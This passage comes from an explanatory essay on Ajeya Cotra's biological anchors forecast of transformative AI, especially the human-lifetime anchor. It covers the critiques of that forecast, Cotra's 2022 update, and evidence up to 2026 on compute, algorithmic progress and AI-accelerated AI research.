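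The lifetime anchor is not a bound in Karnofsky's sense. Evolution is a procedure that has produced intelligence at least once, but nobody in 2020 knew a procedure that would turn 1e24 or even 1e27 FLOP into a transformative model, so being able to afford that much computation did not guarantee that anyone could build one.

Karnofsky had already explained the method to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI: the “biological anchors” method in a nutshell* (2021), which does not mention the lifetime anchor. He focused on the neural network anchors, which produce most of the result, and used the evolution anchor as a very conservative check that still gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. The closest he came to discussing a human lifetime was his mention of meta-learning, or training a model to learn efficiently, which he understood had not been very successful.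 He still thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, partly because someone might find a far more efficient method.

### How others judged the dispute

Alexander liked the lifetime anchor more than Cotra did, and raised its weight to 20 percent when he tried his own numbers in her spreadsheet. In the rough calculation for 2028, this would increase its contribution from 2.5 to 10 percentage points. But he also assumed less spending, slower economic growth and slower hardware progress, which outweighed his assumption of faster algorithmic progress and moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

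Alexander found Yudkowsky's doubts about biological comparisons persuasive. He illustrated them with a Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will get there once they build ships as large as the moon. With a convenient doubling time for ship size, this also happens in 2052. But Alexander did not dismiss the report, partly because of Shulman's argument and partly because Christiano's comparisons suggested that forecasters can allow for the gap between natural and artificial designs. He also noticed that earlier forecasters had expected AI too soon, so their record was poor evidence that Cotra expected it too late. Her dates were close to what he already believed, and the report changed his mind very little.

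On December 20, 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, asking readers to correct his account of Open Philanthropy. He believed that the organization had let badly founded long timelines control its funding, and he gave Cotra's report as the main example. He still called biologically anchored estimates "facially absurd." In the LessWrong discussion, he summarized his 2021 reply as saying that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, but that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long.

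Barnett answered Yudkowsky that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for Cotra's demanding definition of transformative AI, and said his own was around 2045. Kokotajlo recalled in the LessWrong discussion that he had once adjusted the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that intuition came first and the parameters followed. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. The lifetime anchor's weight is especially open to Yudkowsky's complaint because Cotra set it by judgment.

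Another defender, who had worked at a research center funded by Open Philanthropy, called biological anchors the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others. This commenter admitted that the evidence for comparing natural and artificial designs was thin and came mainly from an eight-page document. Better evidence would include more examples, from several periods, and a clear rule for choosing what to compare. The commenter asked, for instance, why forecasters should match the size of a brain to the size of a network instead of matching the computation used to train each. The lifetime anchor matches training computation, while matching size leads to the neural network anchors.

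## Cotra's 2022 update and the evidence since

In August 2022, two years after finishing the draft, Cotra published a new forecast. She put the probability of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her median was ten years earlier than before, and her probability for 2036 had more than doubled, from 15 percent. She expected the numbers to remain volatile.

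### Why the forecast moved

Cotra's most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist at their current pace, and AI makes the field ten times faster, the work would take one year.

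She also began to take more seriously, as a separate hypothesis, a plain language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, but a language model needs about one. Dividing the anchor's 1e31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3e29 FLOP, which is roughly halfway, in orders of magnitude, to the lifetime anchor's 1e28.

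Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and correcting this lowered the cost of every anchor. Her estimate was too low by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly 10. At about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, the bare lifetime anchor costs $1 million instead of $10 million, and its adjusted median of 1e28 FLOP costs $10 billion instead of $100 billion. She put the chance that someone would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion at about 15 percent.

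The remaining reasons were smaller. Profitable AI products would attract more research spending than Cotra had assumed in her trend lines, deep learning had not stalled, and models had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected. However, the 2022 Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters. Cotra had assumed slower growth, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had estimated.

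Some readers objected that a more compute-efficient way of scaling models could hardly make the goal more distant, since a smaller model trained on more data might do just as well. Brains could not easily have evolved in the same direction, because more data for a brain means a longer childhood. If the readers are right, a machine may need more than one human lifetime of experience but much less computation per lifetime than a person.

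### Speeding up research without learning efficiently

Cotra had not become more optimistic about sample efficiency. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model might need long training tasks to become good at learning new skills. In 2022 she saw little evidence that such training could require only modest compute, or that ordinary training alone could match human sample efficiency.

But she now doubted that the first transformative systems would need this ability. A coding model could speed up AI research by working on tasks similar to those it had seen in training. Developers had plenty of data for it, including public code, their own internal code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also preserves most of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper leaves out some of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Cotra expected efficient learners to come later,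 after inefficiently trained coding models had greatly accelerated AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a part of AI research that goes beyond writing code, in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

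The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computation to reach the same results. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months.

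These tasks are easier to score than most real research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented method. The human submissions contained none either, but the experts were better at telling a real improvement from chance variation.

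Models could also complete much longer tasks than before. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra now works, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

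This supports Cotra's view that training on short tasks, which takes relatively little compute, can give models much of the ability they need for longer ones. But developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing whole tasks, so predicting the next word may not have been enough alone.

The most direct evidence on her prediction comes from METR's study of Anthropic in the fall of 2026. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

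Cotra, who did not work on the study, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she reasons in these steps:

- Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
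- Researchers also need computation for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace now takes a speedup of perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computation for experiments probably caused some of it.

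So far, events have followed the order Cotra predicted. AI is speeding up AI research while still needing, as Planned Obsolescence put it earlier in 2026, orders of magnitude more data to learn new skills than more advanced systems would. But her 2022 standard was research moving many times faster, and a doubling at one company falls short of that.

### Two tests of sample efficiency

Cotra also named two results that would count as evidence of human-like learning. One was a model performing well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person sees in a lifetime. The other was a model learning to play an unfamiliar video game decently within a few hours, after practicing on various others.

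She explained why some well-known results did not qualify. A language model can translate a sentence after seeing two examples, but it was already trained on both languages, and a bilingual person would understand the request almost immediately. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, needed a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves. Cotra thought a person would work these out in 15 to 60 seconds. One reader called the comparison unfair, since an adult has already spent years watching things move and collide.

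The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition, comes close to her language test. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Someone who takes in language for three hours a day hears or reads about 300 million words by age 32, so the competition sets a stricter limit on data than Cotra's test.

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. Charpentier and Samuel described it in *GPT or BERT: why not both?* (2024). After training on 100 million words, about a childhood's worth of text, it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored only about 58 percent, where guessing would score 50. This suggests that it learned much of English grammar from that text but very little about the world.

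The competition also showed that computation can partly replace data. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that entries trained with more FLOP tended to score higher. All entrants had the same limit on words, but they could train on the same text many times. This counts against the lifetime anchor without the factor of 1,000, because only that factor leaves room for such repetition.

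For games, the closest test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

That is a clear failure to learn as people do, but the scoring is harsher than Cotra's test. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of a person's actions to the system's, so a system that finishes in ten times as many actions gets 1 percent. Cotra asked for decent play after a few hours, even if the learning was clumsy. The launch results also came before models such as Opus 5.5, so they are weak evidence about what the systems of late 2026 can do.

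### How large training runs have become

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP to train. This is 500 times the bare lifetime anchor of 1e24, half of the anchor's 1e27 median before Cotra's cut, and a twentieth of its 1e28 median after it. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing at its recent rate of 3.6 times a year, the largest run in mid-2026 would use about 2e27 FLOP.

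The raw totals leave out better algorithms, where the report's forecast went most wrong. In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander retold the comparison on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 and applied it to Cotra's report as well. Both models had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times:

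3.6 (training compute) × 3.0 (algorithms) ≈ 10.7 per year

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, but they did not account for companies training their models for longer. Roughly three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from expecting algorithms to improve by only about 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent. Over six years, the difference between growing 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

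When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander considered Cotra's approach largely sound apart from the pace of algorithmic progress. He also argued that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. By that reasoning, leaving out the lifetime anchor would have had little effect on Cotra's median.

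Alexander also thought that AI's success at tasks lasting seconds had ruled out the shortest horizon, because those systems were not yet transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of a useful training example. A model trained on short examples may still be able to do long tasks, so METR's results do not rule out the short-horizon anchor.

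Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make the forecast obsolete. In Alexander's view, this had not happened by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right that the forecast's dates were too late.

### Whether the anchor's median has been passed

At a threefold improvement each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, between 2020 and 2026. This lowers the lifetime anchor's median from 1e28 to about 1.4e25 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The report's limit of 2 OOM would stop the median's fall at 1e26 FLOP, but Grok 4's training compute exceeded both medians.

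| Assumed improvement in algorithms | Median requirement in 2026 | A run of 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3.5 years, as in Cotra's report | ~3e27 | 6 times too small |
| Halving every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found | ~4.4e26 | Just large enough |
| The report's limit of 2 OOM, already reached | 1e26 | 5 times larger than needed |
| Threefold a year, with no limit | ~1.4e25 | About 36 times larger than needed |

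The median has therefore been passed unless algorithms improved much more slowly than Epoch AI's data suggest. Improvement by a factor of about 1.65 a year would have been enough, and even Hernandez and Brown's rate is slightly faster.

The threefold rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to more than 5 each year. Alexander noted that measured rates can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers can't measure the rate for a transformative task because no AI system has completed one.

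Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs. In that case, algorithmic progress would slow down if training runs stopped growing, and a run of 1.4e25 FLOP in 2026 would not do what 1e28 FLOP would have done with 2020 methods. This possibility makes the lowest figure in the table the least reliable. It matters less for the claim that the median has been passed, since the largest runs are big enough to benefit from such algorithms.

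The implications depend on how "transformative" is defined. Under Cotra's original definition, transformative AI would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than usual, which has not happened. This is only moderate evidence against the lifetime anchor, because a median leaves a 50 percent chance that the requirement is higher. If half of the anchor's probability were now ruled out and the other hypotheses lost nothing, its weight would fall from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Even that reduction may be too large, because at Crox's rates the largest runs passed the median only around late 2024. Cotra was also forecasting when training would become affordable, which could be years before anyone built the right model and deployed it across the economy.

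By the lower bar of Cotra's 2022 update, transformative AI looks much closer, and the lifetime anchor's low requirement looks more reasonable. But meeting that bar would not single out the lifetime anchor as correct. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a training run of 5e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 3.6e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, almost exactly what Cotra's brain-sized language model would need. If such a run produced a system that automated AI research, the result would fit that hypothesis at least as well as the idea that a machine can learn with little more computation than a child.

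### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's forecasts kept moving earlier after the 2022 update. In a later online exchange, she gave a milestone weaker than transformative AI a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a median date of 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the probability of transformative AI was about 5 percent by 2028 and about 10 percent by 2031 or 2032.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra wrote that a population of AI systems able to survive and grow without human help was plausible within five to ten years. That month she also gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 came out, she kept the 10 percent estimate and thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

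Later in 2026, Cotra published her guesses on Planned Obsolescence for when AI research would reach three stages of automation. She expected AI systems to be able to continue the research without people, however badly, within a couple of years. A couple of years after that, she expected that removing the AI systems would slow the research more than removing the people. Within one more year, she expected that people would only hinder the research.

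Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30. After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that AI researchers better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027. Tadepalli objected that automating AI research might not lead quickly to superhuman ability in other fields, where data could be much harder to collect.

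In November 2026, Cotra called METR's study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.
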